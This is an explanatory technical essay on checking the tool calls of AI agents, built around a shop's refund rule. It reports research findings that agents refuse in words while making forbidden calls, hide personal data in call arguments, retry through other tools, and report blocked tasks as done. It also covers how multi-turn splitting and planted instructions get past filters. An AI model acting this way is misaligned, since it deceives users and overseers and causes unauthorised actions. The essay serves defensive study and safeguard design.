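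Suppose a customer mentions that her sister's card ends in 4417. The assistant later asks about the refund, and she replies, "Yes, use that one." A classifier that scores each message separately can correctly give both a low score, because neither asks for anything forbidden by itself. Together, though, they ask for a refund that Rule 1 forbids. The customer hasn't tried to hide anything; people normally leave out what they have already said.

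Giving the classifier the whole conversation is the obvious remedy for split requests, but it may not be enough for an agent. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out that harmful intent may become apparent only when earlier requests and the results of tool calls are read together. Checking after every message also creates more chances for false blocks, as does running several checks at once.

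Li, Yu and colleagues (*Unsafer in Many Turns*, 2026) measured how much splitting a request over several turns helps an attacker. They collected 365 harmful tasks for agents with tools such as a web browser, a file system and a database. They then split each task over several user messages, 3.19 on average, and gave both the original and split versions to six models. A language model judged whether the agent had completed the task, and it agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time.

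Agents completed 16 percentage points more of the harmful tasks on average when the requests were split over several messages. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek's increase was small partly because its completion rate was already high, and it reached 89% when the requests were split. GPT-5.2 completed 51% of the tasks under the same condition. All six models now have successors, so these completion rates may be out of date.

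The main experiment tests whether the models themselves refuse. Li and colleagues tested separate filters only in a smaller comparison on 100 of the spread-out tasks, where they added LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails that check both prompts and execution. LlamaFirewall reduced the success rate by 3%.

Their own defence, ToolShield, prepares the agent before deployment. When the operator adds a tool, the agent reads the documentation and writes test cases for ways the tool could cause harm, alone or with other tools. It runs these in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. It then summarises the results in short safety lessons and adds each lesson to a list unless the list already covers it. Once deployed, the agent has the finished list in its context.

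ToolShield lowered the success rate of the spread-out tasks by 30 points on average, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 72% to 22%. With the lessons in place, Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) later reported a similar average drop with ToolShield, from 84% to 55%. A newer method called DART, which intervenes only when a run starts to drift, lowered the rate to 25%, though agents with DART completed somewhat fewer ordinary tasks (85% against 91%).

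ToolShield's lessons make the model more likely to recognise a harmful series of requests, but if the model makes a harmful tool call anyway, nothing in ToolShield stops it.

### A limit in principle

Better training can reduce all of these error rates, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter that judges text by its meaning can bring them to zero. Part of their argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which establishes that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that had to decide whether arbitrary code is harmful would face the same problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory.

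Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation, such as encryption, to its output when a user asks.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which one the user has in mind.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after transformation if the recipient can recover the original.

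For any output the filter would permit and any text it would forbid, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted output. The user might know this transformation, so by the third assumption the filter must forbid the harmless-looking output as well. This applies to every output, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. In set notation, if Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length *n* and *P* is the set of permitted ones, then *P* must be either empty or the whole of Σⁿ.

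The theorem's conclusion is extreme because it requires the filter to be right in every conceivable case. It gives no error rate for ordinary messages, such as refund requests to a shop, which customers rarely encrypt. A classifier that misses 2% of these requests fails the theorem's standard but still stops 98% of them. Glukhov and colleagues also note that models may fail to carry out a transformation correctly, and that the proof does not cover filters that examine the input and output together.

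A person can decode a disguised text, but the shop's payment system accepts only refund requests in its own format, so a disguised refund call would fail. The output theorem therefore matters little for a check on a tool with fixed functions, and much more for a check on a tool that runs arbitrary code, because code can include instructions for decoding itself.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to filters on the user's message. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. A model with enough computing power can open a puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but a filter that runs much faster cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, no efficient prompt filter will work for some models.

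The result is limited to "some models" because the proof constructs a model that behaves this way and does not show that any deployed model does. Ball and colleagues concede that the constructed model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed a theoretical edge case. Their result matters most for operators who put a small, low-compute classifier in front of a much more capable model.

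Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem. They propose access control that decides which tools and data a model may use based on whether the user and the other sources of its input are trusted. A shop that did this could keep the classifier to catch ordinary forbidden requests without relying on it to stop every one.

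## Refusing in words while making the tool call

Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund his lamp to a friend's card. The model might say that refunds go only to the original card, while also calling `issue_refund` in the same response with the friend's card as the destination. The reply filter passes the text because it is a correct and polite refusal, but the harness runs the call and the money goes to the friend.

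A model can refuse a request in its reply and still make the tool call, because the tool-call format doesn't require the two to match. A more accurate reply filter wouldn't help, because the reply contains no violation, disguised or otherwise. An agent also often makes its calls first and writes to the customer once the results are back, so a refund may have gone out before the filter has any text to check.

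Dropping every tool call that arrives with a refusal would also block some correct calls, such as the refund an assistant makes to the original card after declining to send it to a friend's card.

### Scoring the text and the call separately

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model's text and its tool calls disagree. They ran six leading models of the time as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each field had four or five mock tools backed by invented personal data. In seven scenarios per field, someone asked for data the assistant was not allowed to fetch, mostly with added pressure such as a claimed emergency. In two more, someone asked for permitted data.

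Every scenario ran under three system prompts, which are the operator's standing instructions to the model. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. The safety-reinforced prompt also told it to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the tool-encouraging prompt told it to call tools first and often. Two wordings per request, three levels of enforcement and three repetitions brought the total to 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with a forbidden request.

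If *F*(*x*) is the set of forbidden calls a model attempts in run *x*, the measures are:

- TC-safe: *F*(*x*) is empty.
- T-safe: the final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data.
- GAP: the run is T-safe, but *F*(*x*) is not empty.
- LEAK: *F*(*x*) is not empty, and the final reply contains planted personal data.

Code inspected the tool calls, and text patterns detected refusals. A low GAP rate does not prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses scores zero. The percentages in the table are out of the runs with forbidden requests, about 756 for each model and prompt.

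| Model | TC-safe, neutral | TC-safe, safety | TC-safe, encouraging | GAP, neutral | GAP, safety | GAP, encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

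Depending on the model, the wording of the system prompt shifted the TC-safe rate by 21 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 57 (GPT-5.2) percentage points. Of the 18 comparisons between prompts, 16 remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. An operator who tests a model under one prompt therefore knows rather little about how it will behave under another.

Much of this movement comes from models using their tools less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool call in 74% of its neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, its TC-safe rate was 24%, compared with 11% to 15% for the other five models. For GPT-5.2, the safety prompt raised the share of runs without a call from 22% to 67%, but the TC-safe rate among runs with a call rose only from 11% to 15%. DeepSeek's odd result has the same cause, because it called its tools less when the prompt encouraged more calls. Cartagena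 and Teixeira could not explain why. They also did not measure how fewer calls would affect honest customers, because the study used permitted requests to test the scoring code rather than to check whether the assistant still did its job.

Even under the safety prompt, models refused in their text but made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. All six models did this. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52. Nearly half of the 219 came from the legal field, where talk of privilege and confidentiality reliably triggers refusals in the text.

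A reply filter has access only to the refusals, so the share of refusals that accompany a forbidden call is the more useful number for its operator. Under the safety prompt, this share ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 replies and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%).

Most forbidden calls did not come with a refusal. Averaged over the six models, about 36 in 100 runs under the safety prompt contained a forbidden call. Of those 36, roughly 23 ended with a reply that repeated personal data, 5 with a refusal, and the other 7 or 8 with neither. A reply filter that scans for personal data could catch the first group, but only after the call had run, and it would miss the other third. Some of the runs had blocking switched on, and more of them would have leaked without it.

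Some of the 219 cases are less serious than they seem. The text score uses the final reply, after the calls have ended, so a model may have fetched the data, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this and argue that the call is itself the violation. That is clearly right for a refund, which a later refusal does not reverse, but more debatable for a lookup whose result never leaves the conversation. The mock tools also returned everything they held regardless of the arguments, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a model had no way to make a limited query.

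The scoring has two known errors, which have opposite effects on the GAP rates. On permitted requests, the code wrongly found a forbidden call in 3.8% of runs, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek. The refusal patterns agreed with a language model's judgement 97% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were refusals the patterns had missed, so this error probably makes the GAP rates a little low.

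In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) removed the doubt about timing by counting only refusals that a model wrote in the same turn as the call. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page and made plainly harmful requests, without using any tricks. A refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls, and the rate ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

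Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. It called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but when it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge almost two thirds of the time. Checking only the tool calls is therefore not enough when the text itself can do harm.

Cartagena and Teixeira also sorted the failed runs by the kind of reasoning and text in them. They call this analysis exploratory because it relied on keywords and nobody checked its accuracy. In 222 of 254 failed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the risk and went ahead anyway. In one, the model identified and rejected the manipulation in its reasoning, then concluded that the tools' access controls would determine what was allowed, and requested four production credentials. Blocking was on in that run and stopped the requests, but nothing would have stopped them if the operator had relied on the model to refuse and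 left the tools unprotected. GPT-5.2 sometimes masked personal data in its text while including the real values in the arguments of its calls, so a filter that reads only the text would miss them.

### What a count of blocked calls measures

The three levels of enforcement in the study were no monitoring, silent logging, and blocking. Blocking returned a denial message to the model and removed personal data from tool results. TC-safe counts attempts, so a run with a blocked call is still scored as unsafe.

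Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced LEAK in all six models, by 6 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 31 points (GLM-4.7), but attempts did not measurably fall. No model's TC-safe rate differed by more than 4.5 points between the unmonitored and blocked runs, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect an effect of 10 to 13 points, so a smaller deterrent effect remains possible.

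The experimental setup makes this finding less surprising. Nothing in a model's input indicated that a check was in place until a call was denied, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. Each run started with no memory of the last, so a denial could not affect later runs. A model that stopped after its first denial would therefore have scored the same as one that kept trying. The result shows that installing a check does not by itself make a model's first attempt less likely, but it doesn't show whether describing the check in the model's instructions would.

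Cartagena and Teixeira have only preliminary observations of what models do after the check denies a tool call. Some models stopped, others tried again through different tools, and in extreme cases a model reported that it had completed a task the check had blocked. If that task were a refund, a customer who received the message would expect money that had not been sent.

A working check therefore produces a steady count of blocked calls when the requests and the model stay the same, and an operator has no reason to expect the count to fall as the model "learns". A falling count is harder to interpret. Suppose the shop's model attempts 300 forbidden refunds in a month and the check blocks 95% of them, or 285. The next month, the log shows 190 blocked calls.

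| Invented case | Forbidden calls attempted | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Second month, if a new prompt reduced attempts | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Second month, if a new refund tool bypasses the check | 300 | 190 | 110 |

The last two rows have identical logs, but the shop loses eleven times as many refunds in one as in the other. The shop could tell them apart only by comparing the log with the payouts in its payment system.

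Retries and false blocks also inflate the count of blocked calls. A model that tries the same refund four times adds four for one customer, so it makes sense to count conversations as well. False blocks can outnumber correct ones, as with text classifiers, because most requests are within policy.

To reduce attempts, an operator has to change something that affects the model before it acts. The safety prompt reduced attempts in all six models, raising TC-safe rates by 15 to 42 points over the neutral prompt.

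### The same request with and without tools

Operators may also choose a model because it refuses harmful requests in chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether those refusals carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched triplets across finance, healthcare, education and law. Each triplet contains the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools available under added pressure. Half the triplets are harmful and half benign. Twenty rules written in code, one for each tool, determine whether a call is forbidden.

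Their main measure, conditioned divergence, considers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = (refused in chat, and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

A model therefore can't lower its score by refusing less often in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools | Divergence, ordinary request | Divergence, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
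| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but made a forbidden call for about 150 of those once it had tools. Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share in chat, but was less than half as likely to make a forbidden call for a request it had refused. So a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to what it will do with tools. Most of the divergence between chat refusals and tool calls occurred with ordinary requests, and pressure increased it in only two of the five models.

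The refusal and the tool call in this measure come from two different conversations, whereas in GAP both come from the same run. A high divergence means that a chat test predicts tool use poorly. It does not show that the model also refused in its text during the tool run, although Gupta and colleagues print examples where it did.

Low divergence can again reflect low activity. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. The scoring rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, which is small compared with Qwen's 52% but matters more for Command R.

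The design leaves it unclear whether wording or tool access made the difference, because the prompts for the tool runs also named specific tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these effects in eight open models, using a public set of harmful agent tasks. Instructions to behave like an agent made no consistent difference. Showing the models the tools while asking for a conversational answer lowered refusals in all eight, by 6 to 39 percentage points in the version that didn't tell them to make a call. When the prompt also told them to act, the total drop ranged from 16 points (Gemma-4-12B) to 84 (Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% refused to 10%). A chat test without tools is therefore likely to overstate how often a model will refuse once it is deployed with them, even when nobody has asked it to act.

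### A signal for refusal inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that the mismatch arises because safety training mostly rewards refusals in text and has less effect on the choice of tool calls. Their behavioural data can't confirm this, but researchers can look for evidence in the internals of open models.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Gupta and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, and took the difference at one layer:

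*r* = (*μ*_harmful − *μ*_benign) / ‖*μ*_harmful − *μ*_benign‖

The further a prompt's activations lie along the refusal direction *r*, the stronger the refusal signal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the same harmful request came with tools.

A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls. When a random run with an unsafe call is compared with a random run without one, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The signal might be a useful warning, but only for an operator who runs an open model and can read its activations.

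Gupta and colleagues then restored the signal during each tool run by replacing its value with the one from the matching chat run, and counted how many unsafe calls no longer occurred.

| Model | Unsafe calls that went away | Replaced by no call | Replaced by a safe call | Unsafe share of remaining calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% | 93% |
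| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% | 96% |

Every model but Gemma still made most of the unsafe calls. When an unsafe call was dropped, the model usually made no tool call in its place. The signal seems to affect whether the model acts at all, and to contain little information about which action would be allowed. In the shop, strengthening the signal would tend to prevent a refund to the wrong card without producing the refund to the right card that Rule 1 requires.

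Pushing the signal above its chat level had the same side effect. The setting that nearly eliminated Llama's unsafe calls also reduced its tool use on benign requests from 93% to 12%. But a small push cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts and left its benign tool use intact.

The name "refusal direction" also fits some of these models poorly. Removing the direction made three of them refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Rodríguez and colleagues offer a somewhat different account, in which the models still detect harmful requests when tools are present but refuse only when the signs of harm are much stronger.

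However, a model's text and tool calls are partly linked. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with normal answers, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points while at least 95% of benign calls remained. The other four lost benign calls or produced broken ones. This is a pilot with one training run per model, but it suggests that teaching a model to refuse in words sometimes changes its tool calls too.

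### Larger and newer models

The five models in *Behavior Beyond Text* are fairly small or old, and newer versions have replaced most of those in *Mind the GAP*. A broader test gives some grounds for optimism. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on plainly unethical workplace requests in five languages, with 194,400 trials in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each made no substantive tool calls in 6,480 trials. Gemini also completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a separate comparison, so it wasn't simply avoiding tools.

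Of the 16,822 trials with a substantive call, 8.6% combined a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection. The share was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and zero for several other models. These labels come from a language model and are uncertain. Bonás and colleagues used 83 trials labelled by a person to correct for the labelling model's errors, which raised the estimate to 12.9%, with a range of 5% to 24%. When they replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed a record or another part of the system.

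The good results apply to requests that are obviously wrong, such as filtering job applicants by sex. Sending a refund to a friend's card is not unethical, so a model that reliably declines to discriminate will not necessarily decline the refund.

For models released since mid-2026, the closest measurements come from robotics. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five dangerous tasks with household objects. The models refused 73% of the requests in chat and 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models then controlled a real robot and refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed its grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in chat but none on the real robot.

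Refusals stayed at 18% when the prompt listed the objects, which suggests that failures to recognise objects on camera don't explain much of the drop. On three of the tasks, models given the list refused 172 of 210 times when they only had to describe a plan, but never when they controlled the robot. Sun and colleagues used a single wording for each task and few trials per model, and moving a robot arm is very different from issuing a refund. Still, their results make it hard to argue that only earlier models had the problem.

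Asking a model about its intentions doesn't reliably show what it will do, either. *SEAM* (2026) reports that agents operating ordinary computer screens often identified a harm when asked, and often in their own reasoning, but then confirmed the action anyway. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models professed strong commitment to their rules in every run but under pressure broke them in 3% to 6% of runs.

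## How a check on the tool call decides

A proposed tool call shows what the model is about to do, so an operator who checks the call doesn't have to infer this from the model's words. A deterministic check uses code to decide whether the call may run, and the same call in the same state always gets the same result.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

The check sits between the model's response and the tool, and works in five steps:

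1. The harness receives the response and holds back every tool call in it.
2. The check reads each call's function name and arguments, and rejects a call it cannot parse.
3. It looks up the records the rules need, such as the order and the card that paid for it.
4. It evaluates every rule that applies to this tool.
5. It allows the call, denies it, or returns a correction that tells the model what to change.

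Rule 1 of the shop, that refunds go only to the original payment method, takes very little code:

```
function check_refund(call, orders):
    order = orders.find(call.order_id)
    if order is missing:
        return DENY("order not found")
    if call.destination != order.paid_with:
        return DENY("refund must go to " + order.paid_with)
    return ALLOW
```

Suppose a customer paid for the broken lamp, order 5120, with a card ending in 8032, and her sister has a card ending in 4417.

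| Step | Refund to her own card | Refund to her sister's card |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | order 5120, $60, card 8032 | order 5120, $60, card 4417 |
| Shop's record | paid with card 8032 | paid with card 8032 |
| Comparison | same card | different card |
| Verdict | allow | deny: "refund must go to card 8032" |
| Effect | $60 goes out | no money moves |

The function would also allow a $5,000 refund to the right card, because Rule 1 doesn't mention amounts. Each of the shop's rules needs its own test, and a call should run only if it passes all of them. The check has to get the original card from the shop's records. If it took the card from the conversation, a model that had misunderstood the customer or been manipulated could supply the same wrong card for both sides of the comparison.

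The wording of a denial matters because it affects what the model does next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against allow and forbid rules. After a denial, the system can end the run, ask the user, or send the agent an error message. The default message gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. That suits an agent that has followed a planted instruction but still has a legitimate task to finish. In the shop, though, the same message might lead the model to offer the sister a gift card, so a message that names the one acceptable card is safer.

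### Why rewording cannot change the verdict

The check is a function *g* of the proposed call *c* and the state *s*:

verdict = *g*(*c*, *s*)

The check computes its verdict *g*(*c*, *s*) from the proposed call *c* and the state *s*, so the customer's message can affect the verdict only by changing which call the model proposes. Two messages that lead the model to propose the same call in the same state get the same verdict. For example, a polite request, a claimed emergency and an instruction hidden in a product review all end in the same denial if each leads the model to propose refunding order 5120 to card 4417 in that state.

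If a customer attempts the same forbidden refund 50 times, the check on the tool call denies it every time, however the customer words the request. Knowing the rule doesn't help the customer, because no wording makes card 4417 equal to card 8032. A text classifier may eventually let a blocked request through if the customer keeps rewording it.

But rewording can still change which call the model proposes. Shi and colleagues note that small changes in wording that don't change the meaning can lead an agent to different decisions. If one wording produces a refund and another a gift card, `check_refund` never examines the gift card call. A customer with two orders might also phrase a request so ambiguously that the model refunds the wrong order to the card that paid for it. That call passes Rule 1 even though the customer didn't ask for that refund.

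The argument also fails for a rule that reads text. A rule that searches the customer's messages for "I agree" is deterministic, but a customer who agrees in other words gets a different verdict. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) observe in *POLICYGUIDE* that two existing guards that track the order of events reduce what people say to predicates or keyword matches. A check on text inside a call, such as the body of an email, has the same difficulty as a filter on messages. A tool that runs shell commands is harder still to check, because many different commands have the same effect, and a deterministic rule that recognises one may miss another.

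### Rules about earlier events

Many rules depend on what has already happened, which a comparison like the one in `check_refund` cannot capture. LeanGuard, the system in *LEANGUARD*, handles such rules and comes with a proof that it evaluates them correctly. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. They contain three kinds of rules:

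- A permit places an action in a class the agent may take. Without one, LeanGuard denies the call.
- A requirement adds a condition, such as that the order belongs to the customer.
- A forbid blocks the action whatever the other rules allow.

If *x* contains the proposed call, the evidence from the records and the history of earlier events, LeanGuard decides as follows:

allow(*x*) ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no forbid holds ∧ no error occurred

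The last condition makes the check fail closed, meaning it denies a call whenever it cannot evaluate a relevant rule. Suppose a rule blocks refunds on orders that have already been refunded, and an order's refund record is damaged. A careless program might treat "already refunded" as false and let the refund through. LeanGuard distinguishes a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and denies the call in the second case.

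Three operators refer to the past. ONCE requires that a matching event occurred earlier, for example that the agent looked up the order before refunding it. PREVIOUS requires that something was true at the preceding relevant event. SINCE requires that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event, for example that the customer has stayed logged in since proving who she is. A rule can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events about the same order, customer or conversation.

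LeanGuard also records an allowed call before the tool runs. If the payment system responds slowly and the model repeats the refund call, the first call is already on record, so a rule that allows only one refund can block the second.

The proof covers every policy in this language and every possible history. It shows that if LeanGuard allows a call, then the call, the evidence and the history satisfy the rules under a separate mathematical definition of temporal logic. Lean checks the proof once, when the operator builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof. This rules out evaluator errors such as mishandling SINCE and allowing a call that breaks the rules.

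The guarantee does not cover whether the rules match the shop's written policy, or the step from what a customer says to a record that she agreed. It holds only if the records are accurate and every consequential call passes through the check.

### What LeanGuard costs in completed tasks

*LEANGUARD* reports tests on τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark, which adds a telecom company to the shop and the airline. The policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without a guard, with LeanGuard giving bare denials, and with LeanGuard giving denials that identified the broken rule and included a hint.

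Without a guard, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher because the replay could not check whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard there were none, but this follows from its design, since it passes on only the calls its policy allows. The test is more useful for measuring LeanGuard's drawbacks.

| Tasks completed | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
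|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

With feedback, the overall drop of 1.8 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance, but retail, the domain most like the shop, lost 7.9 points. Some of the loss may come from rules that are too strict. Of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped in the guarded runs, 164 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, one of which lets an agent modify each retail order only once. Another 72 were stopped because of a fault in handling the precision of prices. Together these are about 14% of all stops.

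Feedback helped the models recover from denials, but they still rarely did. Models repeated the same call after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of denials that included the broken rule and a hint. With this feedback, the share of denied actions that a model later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Many denials could not be fixed quickly because the action was forbidden, the model had already done it, or the tool belonged to the customer.

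LeanGuard can also search for a correction itself by trying small changes to the arguments. It returns a change only if it can prove that the policy allows the new call. When run afterwards on the recorded denials, this search repaired 88 of the 252 caused by wrong argument values, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. It repaired 64 of 65 denied returns by switching the refund to the order's original payment method, the same correction that `check_refund` suggests.

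No model in the test received these repairs, so their effect on completed tasks is unknown. The customer may also not want the allowed call. Someone who asked for a refund to a new card because the old one has expired may prefer to keep the lamp, so the assistant should ask before it uses the repaired call.

### The attacks that remained

DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in simulated applications, tests LeanGuard against people trying to cause harm. The same five models ran in seven DTap domains, with and without LeanGuard.

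| Domain | Honest tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% | 27.6% → 0% |

Direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the models also completed far fewer honest tasks. LeanGuard's policy in this test let agents read public data and the customer's own records but not change anything, so it blocked customers' trades as well as attackers'. In the medical domain it also blocked patient registration, which accounts for about half of the honest tasks that the models could complete only without the guard.

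Honest telecom tasks rarely require changes, so a check that blocks every change would interfere with few of them. *LEANGUARD* cites telecom as evidence that protection need not reduce usefulness, but the result doesn't show how well a policy would separate allowed changes from forbidden ones, which matters to a shop that issues many refunds. The rates also exclude the 14% of guarded runs that received no score, often because the conversation had grown too long.

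With LeanGuard on, 289 attacks still succeeded, although it allowed no calls that changed a record in any of them. It allowed no calls at all in 158 of these attacks and only calls that read data in the other 131. The harm came from the models' replies, which gave customers a wrong bill amount, asked for card details under a false pretext, misstated company policy or altered a diagnosis.

Some attacks in customer service and travel need no tool call, and the benchmark scores them on the reply alone. These succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. A business that checks every tool call still needs to filter what its assistant tells customers.

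### Rules that people write

Someone has to write the rules, and an error in them leads to wrong verdicts. In Progent, each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Progent checks the forbid rules first and denies any call that no rule allows. Its conditions can compare an argument with a fixed value or a pattern, but they cannot look up an order. To enforce Rule 1, the policy would have to contain the right card number and be rewritten for every order.

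Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request and update it as tool results come in. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy *P* with the new one *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the update automatically when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An update that would allow anything new needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the operator chooses. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only about 6% of updates needed it.

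Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. In these tests the system approved every expansion of the policy automatically, so the figures do not depend on careful users. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

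Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest. A policy written from the user's request protects that user from planted instructions, but it may permit whatever the user asked for. A customer who wants the refund put on her sister's card could get a policy that allows it, unless the shop adds fixed rules, which Progent evaluates first. On τ²-bench, which judges runs against the company's policy, *LEANGUARD* found forbidden changes in 36 of 1,390 runs with Progent's automatic policies and in 28 without a guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

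Even a deterministic check depends on the user's wording when its rules are written from the user's request. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model, and 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. Twelve of these came from two tasks in which the user asked for a bill to be paid but did not name the recipient's account. A policy based on such a request cannot specify which account may be paid, so the attacker's account number passed.

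*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The condition can be any function in code, so it can look up records, as Rule 1 requires.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 25 kinds of risky code. They counted 333 flagged programs among the 422 the agent tried to run. After inspecting the flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six would have been a false block without a person to overrule it. For a household robot, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task in the test, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Since they based the rules on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, the rules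 could well miss an unfamiliar risk.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules, which caught 87% of the risky code in cases o1 had not seen. For the robot, they report a precision of 95.56% (the share of stopped actions that were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous actions that the rules stopped). They also describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which conflicts with the recall figure. In one error, o1 turned a guideline against unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. In another, it wrote a rule about deleting important files that covered only the files in its examples.

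### Rules compiled from the policy text

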